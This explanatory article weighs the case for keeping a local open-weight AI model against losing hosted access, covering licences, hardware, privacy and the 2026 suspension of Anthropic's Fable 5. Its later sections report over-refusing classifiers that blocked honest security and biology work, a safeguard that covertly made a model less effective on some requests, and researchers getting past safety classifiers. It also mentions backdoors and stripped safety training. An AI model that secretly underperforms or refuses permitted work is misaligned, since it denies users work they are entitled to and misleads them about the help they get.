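# Keeping a local open-weight AI model as insurance against losing access to AI

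## What an open-weight model is and what running one locally involves

An open-weight model is an AI model that its developer lets the public download, as a file of numbers, and run on their own computers. Most people instead use a hosted model, which runs in a company's data centre and is reached through a website or an app. The company can change its terms, raise its price, close the service or turn a customer away. For that reason, some people advise individuals and small organizations to keep a local model, meaning an open-weight model on hardware they own and control, much as a household with unreliable mains power keeps a generator.

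The numbers in the file are the model's weights, also called parameters. A developer starts training with largely arbitrary values and adjusts them, using an enormous amount of text, until the model is good at predicting what comes next. After that the values stay fixed. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) treat the weights as the central part of any release in *Beyond the Binary*, because they hold what the model learned in a very expensive training process. Someone with the file and a large enough computer therefore has the model itself.

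Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce an answer, a program splits the user's text into tokens, combines them with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions, and gets a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A one-page answer takes several hundred repetitions. None of these steps needs an internet connection.

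### From a downloaded file to an answer

Suppose a lawyer who works alone uses a hosted model for one job, turning a thick client file into a two-page chronology of who did what and when. She wants to be able to do that job on her own computer if the service disappears.

As of early December 2026, the newest candidate is Qwen4-35B-A3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. According to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026), it handles text, images and video and can process more than a million tokens at a time, well over a thousand pages. It runs in llama.cpp, Ollama and MLX, three free programs for running models on personal computers.

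The lawyer installs one of these programs and chooses a model. The program downloads the file from Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish their weights, loads it into memory and waits for text. Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026), written for a model of similar size, gives the whole procedure as two typed commands. The first installs llama.cpp, and the second starts a server on the user's machine. Other software on that machine can then reach the model at 127.0.0.1, the address any computer uses for itself. The lawyer pastes in her client file and reads the chronology the model produces. This would work even if she unplugged the network cable before pasting in the file. The technical publisher O'Reilly describes the upkeep as minimal for one person or a small team, since Ollama runs in the background and moving to a newer model takes a single command.

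The model file replaces only part of the service she was paying for. The host also provided web search, document storage and customer support, which she has to replace or do without. *Unlocking the Weights*, a guide for companies by the law firm Cooley, adds that whoever runs a model is also responsible for securing it, maintaining it and checking its output, often without a host's promise to cover legal claims. Running the model locally does keep her clients' papers in the office.

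Her download will probably be a compressed copy. Developers commonly publish each weight at 16 bits of precision, and quantization shrinks the file by rounding the weights so that each takes fewer bits. This lowers the model's quality slightly, and rounding to fewer bits lowers it more. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) ran a quantized copy of an earlier Alibaba model, Qwen3.6-27B. The original file was 55.6 gigabytes, and his copy, from a firm called Unsloth, was 16.8 gigabytes, or about five bits per weight.

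Some developers round a model's weights before they publish it. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese laboratory Z.ai, has 753 billion parameters, and Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion. Yet Willison lists the two downloads at almost the same size, 1.51 and 1.56 terabytes, which implies that Moonshot stores each weight in four to five bits. A parameter count alone is therefore a poor guide to file size.

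The "A3B" in the name of the lawyer's model refers to active parameters, the part of the weights that the computer uses for any one token. Alibaba built the model as a mixture of experts, a design that divides many of the weights into separate groups. Each token goes through 8 of 256 such groups plus one that all tokens share, according to *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B, the First Open Qwen 4 Model* (Faisal, 2026). The computer therefore uses only 3 to 4 billion of some 35 billion parameters for a given token. The next token may need a different eight groups, so the computer must keep all of them available. Broadly, the total number of parameters determines how large a machine she needs, and the number of active parameters determines how fast it answers. The name also leaves out about 20 billion further parameters, which serve as a lookup table for short runs of tokens. A model without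 this division into groups is called dense and uses all its weights for every token.

Chinese laboratories lead in publishing open-weight models. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond DeepSeek* that more than a dozen Chinese organizations were releasing powerful ones. In the December 2025 leaderboard they reproduced, Chinese laboratories had 23 of the 25 top-scoring open models, and Mistral, a French company, and OpenAI had one each. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Tencent have released more since, as have American companies. Raschka's running log in *Blog and Notes* (2026) lists Google's Gemma 4 in April, the 975-billion-parameter Inkling from the startup Thinking Machines in July, Meta's Muse Glimmer in August and Amazon's 1.1-trillion-parameter Ergo in early December. Open-weight models vary in size by a factor of more than a thousand. The smallest Gemma 4 has about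 2 billion parameters and suits phones and other small devices. Willison calls 27 billion an excellent size for a reasonably well-equipped laptop, while Kimi K3 needs a server.

### Who can end each arrangement

The lawyer could get her chronologies from a closed model on a company's computers, an open one at home, or either of two arrangements in between. Rented hosting, in the third row below, means that she hires a computer in a data centre, copies the weights onto it and runs the model there herself.

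| Arrangement | Who can end it | What the lawyer has left |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted closed model | The developer, which decides who may serve the model | Nothing of that model |
| Hosted open-weight model | The host, for its own service | The same model from another host, or a download |
| Open-weight model on rented hosting | The cloud company that owns the computers | Her copy of the weights, if she kept one elsewhere |
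| Local model | No outside company | Everything, until the hardware fails or someone takes it |

The same publisher can appear in several rows. In November, Stan (2026) reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* that Alibaba was keeping Qwen4-Max, its new 2.4-trillion-parameter flagship, closed, unlike earlier Qwen flagships. Less than three weeks later, it released the weights of the far smaller Qwen4-35B-A3B. A lawyer who had come to rely on Qwen4-Max could not run it locally and could only get a smaller Qwen model.

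A company that hosts an open-weight model can still cut off a customer, but the customer may be able to get the same model from another host. The cloud company Databricks, for example, offers Moonshot's Kimi models on terms that let it "immediately suspend or terminate" access. In July 2026, Moonshot itself stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because, as Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Moonshot released the weights on 27 July, and the same day Willison found seven providers selling access to K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models.

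That option is limited, at least for K3. Moonshot's licence requires any company that sells access to models to sign a separate agreement before using K3 commercially if its corporate group takes in more than $20 million over twelve months. The newsletter Interconnected called the threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models already passes it. Moonshot therefore has considerable control over who else may host K3. The requirement doesn't apply to the lawyer, who doesn't sell access to models.

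A user who runs an open-weight model on a rented computer no longer depends on an AI company, but does depend on the cloud company. If the cloud company closes the account, the user loses access to the running model. A user who has saved the weights on a disk at home can run the model again on another company's machines. For models too large to run on a home computer, keeping a copy of the weights and renting a computer is therefore a reasonable compromise.

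Developers increasingly sell a model as a hosted service first and publish the weights later. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.4 in November 2026 and, as Willison noted, promised to release the weights after completing "necessary safety hardening". Until the weights are published, such a model belongs in the first row of the table.

### Licences, and whether a publisher can take one back

"Open source" is a stricter term than "open-weight", although headlines often use the two interchangeably. In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI. By O'Reilly's summary, it requires developers to release the weights, the training code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to reproduce the system. Almost no well-known models qualify. Olmo, from the Allen Institute for AI, does, but it is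 much less capable than the leading open-weight models.

This matters less to the lawyer than one might expect, because she can run an open-weight model without seeing the original data. She can even fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on her own examples. She cannot check what went into it, and no one outside Alibaba can rebuild it from scratch. The missing recipe would be a problem if publishers stopped releasing new models and somebody had to carry on the work, but it doesn't affect a copy that already runs.

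The licence determines what she may do with her copy. Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B under a standard software licence, the Apache Software Foundation's *Apache License 2.0* (2004). It gives everyone "perpetual" and "irrevocable" copyright permission to copy, modify and redistribute the model, commercially or not. The conditions apply mostly to people who pass copies on, who must include the licence, mark the files they changed and keep the existing notices. A user who sues someone, claiming that the model infringes a patent, loses the patent permissions that came with it. The model comes without a warranty, so the lawyer bears the risk of errors such as a wrong date in a chronology.

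Alibaba therefore cannot cancel the permission the lawyer already has, even if it takes down the download page or releases its next model on harsher terms or not at all. The MIT licence, the other common choice, is much shorter and allows much the same, but it has no clause on revocation.

Other licences are more restrictive. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* still govern the open-weight models it released before Gemma 4, which is under Apache 2.0 (*Gemma 4*, 2026). If a user breaches any of these terms, Google may end the agreement, and the user must then delete every copy, including modified versions. Google also reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise" if it reasonably believes that someone is in breach. A user who follows the terms has little to fear, because Google cannot terminate the agreement without a breach. Still, the terms protect users much less than an irrevocable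 licence does, and models under the two kinds of licence can look identical on a download page.

It is unclear whether open-weight licences are becoming looser or stricter. Meinhardt and colleagues saw Chinese developers loosening their terms. Alibaba had limited some 2024 models to research and then released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0, and DeepSeek moved from a restrictive licence to MIT within weeks. Cooley, writing later, finds open-weight licences "increasingly customized", with limits on commercial use, on volume or on using a model's output to train a competitor. Moonshot fits Cooley's description. Its 2025 licence for Kimi K2 required only that very large businesses display the model's name, but a year later Moonshot introduced the separate agreement for K3. Both accounts can be right, because the small models that people run at home tend to have freer licences. Qwen4-35B-A3B, Muse Glimmer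 and Gemma 4, for example, are all under Apache 2.0.

A file of weights does not send data back to anyone, so in practice Google has no obvious way to restrict an old Gemma model on a laptop with no internet connection. Özcan and colleagues regard this as a danger because nobody can recall released weights and licence terms are often hard to enforce. They cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly forbade. A practising lawyer, by contrast, would presumably delete her copy if a contract obliged her to. Her best protection is to read the licence before she downloads the model and to save a copy of it with the weights.

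## The insurance argument, premise by premise

The advice to keep a local model rests on a short argument, although the people who give the advice seldom spell out every step:

1. Users can lose hosted access, or it can get worse.
2. A local model would replace enough of it.
3. The cost of keeping one is bearable.
4. The local model will stay useful and lawful.
5. The risks it creates, for its owner and for other people, are acceptable.

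So keeping one is prudent.

The first four premises are mainly empirical. Evidence about account closures, test results, hardware prices and statutes can settle much of them, though what counts as "enough" or "bearable" also depends on the person. A lawyer with a court deadline and a hobbyist could reasonably disagree about premise 2 given the same test results. Premise 5 is moral. Evidence can show how often people misuse open-weight models and how much harm they do, but not how much risk one person is justified in imposing on others to keep a backup.

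Premise 5 also fails to distinguish the lawyer's own copy from the practice of publishing such files. Anyone can already download the file, so her downloading it adds almost nothing to the danger that strangers will misuse it. But her backup depends on somebody having published the file, and publication may be much harder to defend. In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), Dries Buytaert, who founded the web publishing software Drupal, makes a similar distinction, holding developers responsible for testing and release and users responsible for deliberate misuse. He would let a government block a release if the release made catastrophic harm much easier and blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had reached that point, but he thought one eventually would. Someone who agrees with him can approve of the lawyer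 keeping her current model and still oppose the release of its successor.

The argument needs all five premises. A cheap, lawful model is no backup if it can't do the work, and neither is an excellent one that costs more than the work is worth. But premise 1 doesn't require losing access to be likely, just as people insure their houses against fires they don't expect to have.

### What the insurance terms mean for a local model

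Economists call what the lawyer is doing self-insurance, which means spending in advance to make a possible loss smaller, as a farmer does by storing water in case of drought. It isn't insurance in the strict sense, because no insurer is collecting money from many people to compensate the few who suffer a loss. Economists distinguish self-insurance from self-protection, which makes the loss less likely. Reading the host's terms carefully and keeping to them is self-protection. Keeping a local model doesn't affect the chance that the company closes her account, but it reduces her loss if that happens.

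The vocabulary of insurance is still useful, provided each term has an exact meaning.

The *premium* is everything she gives up to have the backup ready. It includes electricity, time spent on setup and maintenance, and any extra she pays for a more powerful computer than she would otherwise have bought. If she needs a powerful laptop for other reasons, her premium may be little more than a few evenings of her time.

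A *covered loss* is an event that ends or degrades the lawyer's hosted access but that the local model would survive, such as a closed account, a discontinued model or a steep price rise. An ordinary insurance policy specifies which losses count. The *Glossary of Insurance Terms* from the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, defines a claim as a request for payment for a loss covered under the policy. The lawyer has no such policy wording for her local model, so she has to work out her own list. Her office insurance may not cover these losses either, because the NAIC defines business interruption as income lost through property damage to a business facility, and a closed account damages no property.

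The *coverage gap* is the difference between what the lost service did for the lawyer and what the local model can do. Insurers call this basis risk, which the US Actuarial Standards Board defines as the risk left over when a protection doesn't perfectly match the exposure. The usual example is a farmer whose policy pays out when rainfall across the region drops below a set level. If only his own fields dry out, he gets nothing. For the lawyer, suppose a chronology takes six hours by hand, one hour with the hosted model and two with the local one, which leaves her more mistakes to correct. The hosted model saves her five hours and the local one four, so the coverage gap is one hour per file. If the local model can't do a job at all, the gap is the whole value of the service. Unlike the farmer, she can measure her gap beforehand by giving both models the same file.

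A *correlated loss* removes hosted access and the local backup together. A long power cut stops her internet connection at once and her laptop a few hours later. A rule forbidding lawyers to use any AI on client papers would also stop her from using either one for that work. Some of the most dramatic reasons for keeping a local model, such as war or the collapse of public order, are partly correlated losses, so they support the purchase less than they seem to.

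The *cost to third parties* is harm to people who neither chose the backup nor benefit from it, such as the victims of a fraudster who has removed a model's safety training. Many ordinary insurance policies include liability cover, which compensates other people for harm the policyholder causes, but a local model provides no such compensation.

### A spare that works every day and gets older

Insurance pays money, which the lawyer could use in many ways, such as hiring a paralegal for a month. A local model is more like a spare wheel, which does one job, usually less well than the original.

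An owner can use a local model every day, unlike a spare wheel. V Buckenham's undated essay *keep your models close* describes occasionally transcribing recordings with MacWhisper, a program that runs a speech model from OpenAI on the user's own computer. Much of the appeal is that the program sits in a folder and "can't go bust". Each transcript makes up for a little of what the owner spent on the model, and regular use also teaches the owner what the model gets wrong. Someone who would want a local model for everyday work anyway gets the insurance for almost no extra money, so the insurance argument hardly matters to the decision.

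The downloaded file also stays the same while hosted models improve. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones, but that figure compares only new releases. An owner who doesn't update for a year falls a further year behind. Whether this matters depends on the work. The lawyer's copy will make a chronology next year as well as it does now, and that may be enough for her unless her clients or opponents come to expect something better.

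### Continuity, privacy and power

Advocates give three reasons for keeping a local model, often within a few sentences of each other. The first is continuity, or being able to keep working when a hosted service fails. The second is privacy from companies and the state. The third is political and concerns how much control over AI a few companies and governments should have. A single download can serve all three purposes, but the argument for each depends on different premises.

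| Premise | Continuity of work | Privacy | Resistance to concentrated power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Loss of access | Essential | Unnecessary, if outsiders can read hosted queries | A few organizations can decide who gets access |
| 2. Replaces enough | Enough of the lost service, until it returns | Enough for all sensitive work, every day | Enough to compete with what the powerful use |
| 3. Bearable cost | For one user | For one user, including daily inconvenience | For very many people |
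| 4. Stays useful and lawful | Through the interruption | As long as the sensitive work goes on | Indefinitely, with new releases |
| 5. Acceptable risks | From this copy and from publishing the model | The same, plus seizure of the computer | From capable models in very many hands |

In *The Case For Open-Weight Models And Why We Can't Trust Frontier Labs* (2026), the security engineer Niels Provos makes the continuity argument from a company's perspective. He objects to building a product on a model whose price, values, refusals and availability can all change while the company's own code stays the same. Programmers can "pin" ordinary software, which means running the exact version they tested for as long as they like, but they can't do this with a hosted model.

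Provos wrote days after a US government order led Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, to withdraw its new Fable 5 from every customer. His less familiar complaint is that access can also get worse in ways a customer might never notice. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with a safeguard that covertly made it less effective on requests aimed at developing frontier language models. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and after protests it switched within days to visibly handing such requests to another model. Provos couldn't show that the safeguard had ever affected his work. But because he couldn't rule out a hidden fault, he had kept Fable 5 away from any code where one would matter, even while he had access to the model.

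Refusals are easier to see. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) recounts how Hugging Face investigated a break-in to its systems that July. The Claude models it tried first refused much of the work because their safeguards didn't distinguish analysing an attack from launching one. Hugging Face switched to a compressed version of the open-weight GLM-5.2, which helped it work out what had happened. The open-weight model made up for help that Hugging Face couldn't get from the hosted models, even though the hosted service was running normally.

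Provos's recommendations are more moderate than his title. He would use conventional software wherever it suffices, hosted frontier models for testing and evaluation, and open-weight models in live products. He defends using hosted models to write code, since the company keeps the code and can review it. He also wants companies to control the weights "wherever you run it", which allows rented hosting. He reports that open-weight models handled his own work on finding security flaws from start to finish, but doing this on consumer hardware remains a goal. His essay therefore supports keeping a copy of a model more strongly than running one at home. On premise 2, he says that a team that has saved its past exchanges with a hosted model can use them to train an open one and recover most of the lost capability, but he gives no measurements for this.

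Privacy works differently, because a hosted service can cause harm even when it is working perfectly. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy, November 2026), Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation imagines a dissident who has one night to plan a protest. If she asks a hosted model for help, her questions may reach the authorities through a legal demand, a rogue employee or a spy. Keeping a local model in reserve doesn't protect her, because she has to use it for every sensitive question, starting with the first.

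Gladstein adds that closed models generally require a credit card from a trustworthy bank, which by his account excludes billions of people. This is a serious point, but it isn't about insurance, since these people have no access to lose. A local model would be the first AI they could use, and many of them would struggle to afford the computer.

Gladstein calls local AI "the holy grail" and concedes that it is still at an early stage. He says the models that fit on a phone aren't powerful enough for the personal agents that activists need. An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a multi-step task. His earlier essay in the Journal of Democracy, *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders*, includes examples such as building financial reports and contacting people on the user's behalf. So premise 2 currently fails on the cheapest hardware for the people he most wants to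 help.

His own organization has found a way around this. In a June 2026 post on the social network Nostr, Gladstein says that graduates of its training camps use a hosted service with a "private" mode, in which the company running the model can't read their data. That is hard to reconcile with his claim in November that open weights are the "only way" for a dissident to use AI without leaking information, unless he also meant open-weight models on other people's computers. Private hosting may be more realistic for someone with only a phone, but she has to trust that the protection works.

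In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, worries about "feeding your entire life to cloud-based AI" and describes the alternative he has built on a laptop. He runs Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B inside a sandbox, where programs can access only the files he allows. A small program he wrote lets the model read his email and messages, but it can't write to anyone else until he confirms. He also keeps a copy of Wikipedia on disk, because every web search reveals something about him to a search engine. Running a model locally is only one part of keeping data private, and a user who connects the model carelessly to the internet can still leak that data.

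Buterin also worries about backdoors, meaning behaviour that a developer deliberately trains into a model to appear only on a certain trigger. Users can't easily rule them out without the training data, which weakens Provos's claim that open weights are "auditable". The owner of a fixed copy can test it as often as he likes, unlike a customer of a hosted model, but he can't tell from the weights what the developer intended.

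Buterin's experience gives mixed support to premise 2. He finds that laptops handle transcription, summaries, translation and proofreading well. His local model wrote a flashcard program and a game of Snake on the first try, but failed repeatedly at a specialized piece of cryptographic code. After trying to write the code by hand, he gave the problem to Claude, which solved it on the first try. He concludes that local AI is "far from powerful enough" for many of the tasks he cares about most. This is one expert's trial of a model that Alibaba has since replaced, so the exact line between what local models can and can't do will have moved. His results are somewhat encouraging for the lawyer, since a chronology is a kind of summary.

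Buterin therefore proposes to keep using hosted models while revealing less to them, for instance by having the local model remove private details from a question before sending it on. He also suggests running the remote model inside protected hardware that keeps its operator from seeing the data. He warns that people break such hardware "all the time", though he thinks it still greatly reduces what leaks.

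The machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel starts from economic power. In *Small, personalized language models as a meaningful step*, an essay dated June 2025 but apparently written a year later, he worries that money now paid to workers will go instead to the companies that supply AI. He admits that local models alone wouldn't prevent this, because an employer can replace someone with a local model just as well as with a hosted one. He proposes that each person train a small model on their own writing, tastes and preferences. If people can use the "Colin model" only by working with Colin, he hopes, the model will make Colin more valuable instead of redundant. Nobody has shown that labour markets would work this way, and the plan also requires a way to prevent the model from being stolen.

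For premise 2, Raffel requires only that local models be "good enough" to speed up most kinds of work, not that they match the frontier. He points to a ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis that placed Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which runs on a good laptop, at around the level of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a well-regarded hosted model. He calls such rankings imperfect, and an average score can hide failures like the one Buterin ran into. He also acknowledges weak points in premises 4 and 5. The best open-weight models depend on rich companies continuing to give away something expensive, and people can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model much more easily than from a hosted one. He wants public money to address the first problem and research to address the second by making misuse too costly to be worthwhile.

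Others put the political case more broadly. In *Open vs. Closed*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, Stanley (2025) asks whether language models will be a centralized technology like nuclear power or a more democratic one like solar power. One of his tests is how practical it is to run them on local hardware. Brookings warns of an "overconcentration of power" if a handful of closed providers dominate. In the June post, Gladstein warns more starkly of a few people with "superpowers" and a permanent underclass without any.

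This case also requires the disputed premise that copies in many private hands limit what powerful organizations can do. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that keeping a copy is prudent for any particular person. One more copy changes the balance of power about as much as one more vote changes a national election. Limiting powerful organizations may be a good reason to act out of public spirit, or to support laws that protect open releases, but it is a weak reason for the lawyer to spend money for her own benefit.

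People can easily get one kind of protection when they wanted another. Someone who installs a local model because surveillance alarms them, and then keeps using a hosted one for everything, has a backup if they lose access to the hosted model but no more privacy than before.

### Three hard cases

Suppose the lawyer installs her model, checks that it starts and never opens it again. She is still insured against losing access to AI, just as a homeowner who never makes a claim is still insured, but she gains no privacy because she doesn't use the model for her work. She also can't be confident that it will work when she needs it. She may have replaced the laptop since, or she may discover on the day of a deadline that the model confuses two witnesses with the same surname. She could check for such problems by running one real client file through it every few months.

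A more doubtful case is a file with no machine able to run it. Simon Willison keeps some favourite models on a USB stick in case civilization collapses, and in *How to run an LLM on your laptop* (2025) he quotes his own description of it as a "weird, condensed, faulty version of Wikipedia". Willison has computers that can run such models, but after a collapse he might not have the electricity. (For that purpose he could also pack the real Wikipedia. The English text takes up 13.82 gigabytes, slightly less than one of the models in a comparison he cites.)

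Disaster planners classify backup sites by how ready they are to use. According to CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, a "hot" site has all the equipment, data and staff an organization needs to carry on, a "warm" site has some of the equipment, and a "cold" site offers little more than space, power and connections. A planning table from the Missouri Office of Administration lists cold sites as low in cost and slow to set up. A model file stored without a computer to run it is similar. It costs next to nothing, but it can't be used until its owner finds a computer, so it doesn't count as a local model. It does protect against the publisher taking down the download page. If hosted access fails as well, the owner has to buy or rent a machine, possibly when many other people are trying to do the same.

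The last case is a club that shares one server. Buterin recommends that people who can't afford a powerful laptop buy one computer with a group of friends and connect to it over the internet. The Human Rights Foundation has tried something similar. Gladstein reports that about $4,500 of equipment runs a model for a dozen people, or $375 each if they split the cost.

The model is local for the friend who keeps the server at home. The other eleven are more like customers of a hosted service, since they need a working internet connection and the goodwill of whoever administers the machine. For continuity, the arrangement should still count as local if the members own the server jointly and each keeps a copy of the weights, because then no outside company can end it and a member who falls out with the others can start again elsewhere. Whether it counts as local for privacy depends on the administrator,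 who may be able to read everyone's questions. A group of dissidents with an informer among them might be safer using a distant company's service. Unlike a single owner, the club also risks overloading its server, which may comfortably handle twelve occasional users but become very slow if the hosted services fail and all twelve need it at once.

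## How people lose access to hosted AI

Premise 1, that users can lose hosted access or see it get worse, is easy to support with examples. The lawyer is much more likely to lose access for an afternoon because of a fault in a data centre than to lose it because of a government order, the example that people who recommend local models tend to cite. It therefore helps to sort losses by who causes them and by what the user no longer has.

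| What the user loses | The company acts | A state acts through the company | An accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole service | Closes an account | Blocks the service in its territory | General outage |
| One model | Retires it | Has it withdrawn or delayed | Fault affecting that model |
| One capability | Refuses certain requests | Demands stricter safeguards | A filter mistakes honest work for misuse |
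| Access for one group | Excludes countries, owners or unvetted users | Bars foreigners or contractors | Regional outage |
| Confidentiality | Stores and reviews conversations | Demands user data | Leak |
| An affordable price | Raises prices or cuts allowances | – | Shortage of computing capacity |

Some of these losses are gatekeeping, in which a company or government decides to deny certain people or uses something that others can still get. The rest are ordinary business risks of depending on a supplier. Gatekeeping isn't always wrong, since a company may have good reason to keep a tool for breaking into computers away from strangers. The distinction matters most for the political argument for local models, because someone who only wants to keep working needs a backup whatever the reason for the loss.

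### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was available to everyone and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. In Fable 5, smaller AI systems called classifiers checked each exchange and blocked anything that looked like hacking. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many harmless requests too.

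Researchers at Amazon found a way past these safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report, and Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

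The letter did not explain the government's concern in detail. Anthropic understood that the bypass was the reason, and thought the reaction was far out of proportion. In later tests, it found that several weaker models could spot the same flaws, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Amazon and the government had the same report and could check the result themselves.

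The government's alarm is easier to understand because Anthropic itself had called its first Mythos model too dangerous to release broadly. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who said that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word". Dean Ball, who briefly served in the Trump administration and now criticizes its AI policy, called the order "cartoonish". He couldn't tell whether officials were punishing Anthropic in particular or were just extreme about national security.

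On 26 June the Commerce Department let a set of trusted American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, about nineteen days after it disappeared.

The service that returned after the suspension was slightly less capable and, for subscribers, more expensive. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine programming. Fable 5 handed those requests to Opus 4.8 and notified the user. Subscribers could at first use up to half their weekly allowance on Fable 5, but after a short period they had to pay for it separately. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints about both changes, and about blocked answers to basic biology questions.

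### How the order worked

American export controls mostly work through published rules on when a company needs a licence to send something abroad. The Commerce Department can also write to a single company to say that it needs a licence for particular exports. Lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter, and the one to Anthropic took effect immediately. Export law can also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the controls could apply to a foreign engineer working in San Francisco.

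The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers the US Commerce Department relied on. One lets it place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown grants that the second concern had some factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do, but finds no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner, including Canadians and Britons.

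Treating the use of a model over the internet as an export was also new. A customer who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer, not the weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of software isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators thought it lacked that power. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeded the department's authority.

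The end of the controls ended the immediate dispute but left the legal question open. If the department's reading of the law is right, it can cut foreigners off from any American hosted model by sending a letter, whereas under the older opinions it would need Congress to authorize it first.

### What users still had

The order left all of Anthropic's other models running, including Opus 4.8. Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so ordinary customers went back to what they had been using the previous Monday. They went without Fable 5's improvements over Opus 4.8 for nineteen days.

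A local model would have made up for little or none of that loss. In the ranking Raffel cites, a leading model for a good laptop was about level with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is older and weaker than Opus 4.8. Someone who had a local model on 12 June would usually have done better to use the weaker hosted model that was still available. The best-known case of a government taking a model away is therefore a poor example of a loss that a local model can make up for.

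Companies that had built Fable 5 into their own software, sometimes through settings that automatically adopt the newest model, were worse off. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that this software could stop working. The law firm also advised companies to check their promises to customers, their data rules and their testing procedures before switching to another model. Companies would have to make the same checks before switching to a local model. The organizations using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems were also worse off, because they had no equal substitute, hosted or local.

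### The Pentagon's label and the GPT-5.6 preview

The government had moved against Anthropic before the June order. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It thought that the law had not caught up with what AI makes possible in surveillance, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

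On 27 February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). According to the same order, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, announced that defence contractors could do no business with the company, even business unrelated to the military, and on 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Three days later, his department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

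Two courts have since reached different conclusions under different statutes. In August the California court ruled that the broad measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect, and argued instead that it could not trust the company. In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the majority held the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing work the Pentagon considered authorized. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought in late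 November that the court probably would.

Part of this is ordinary business, since a customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can go elsewhere, and the California court agreed that the Pentagon may choose any AI company it likes. But telling contractors that they could not use Claude even for unrelated civilian work was gatekeeping. By April, according to MeriTalk, contractors could use Claude for anything except their Pentagon work. That narrower exclusion has now lasted nine months, but the people it affects can use other hosted models. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from.

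On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but, at the government's request, gave it only to a small group of partners. Quartz (2026) reported that there were 20 partners, that two White House offices had made the request, and that the government was approving access customer by customer. According to Fortune (2026), Trump had signed an executive order earlier that month asking agencies to set up a voluntary scheme for companies to show the government new models up to 30 days before release.

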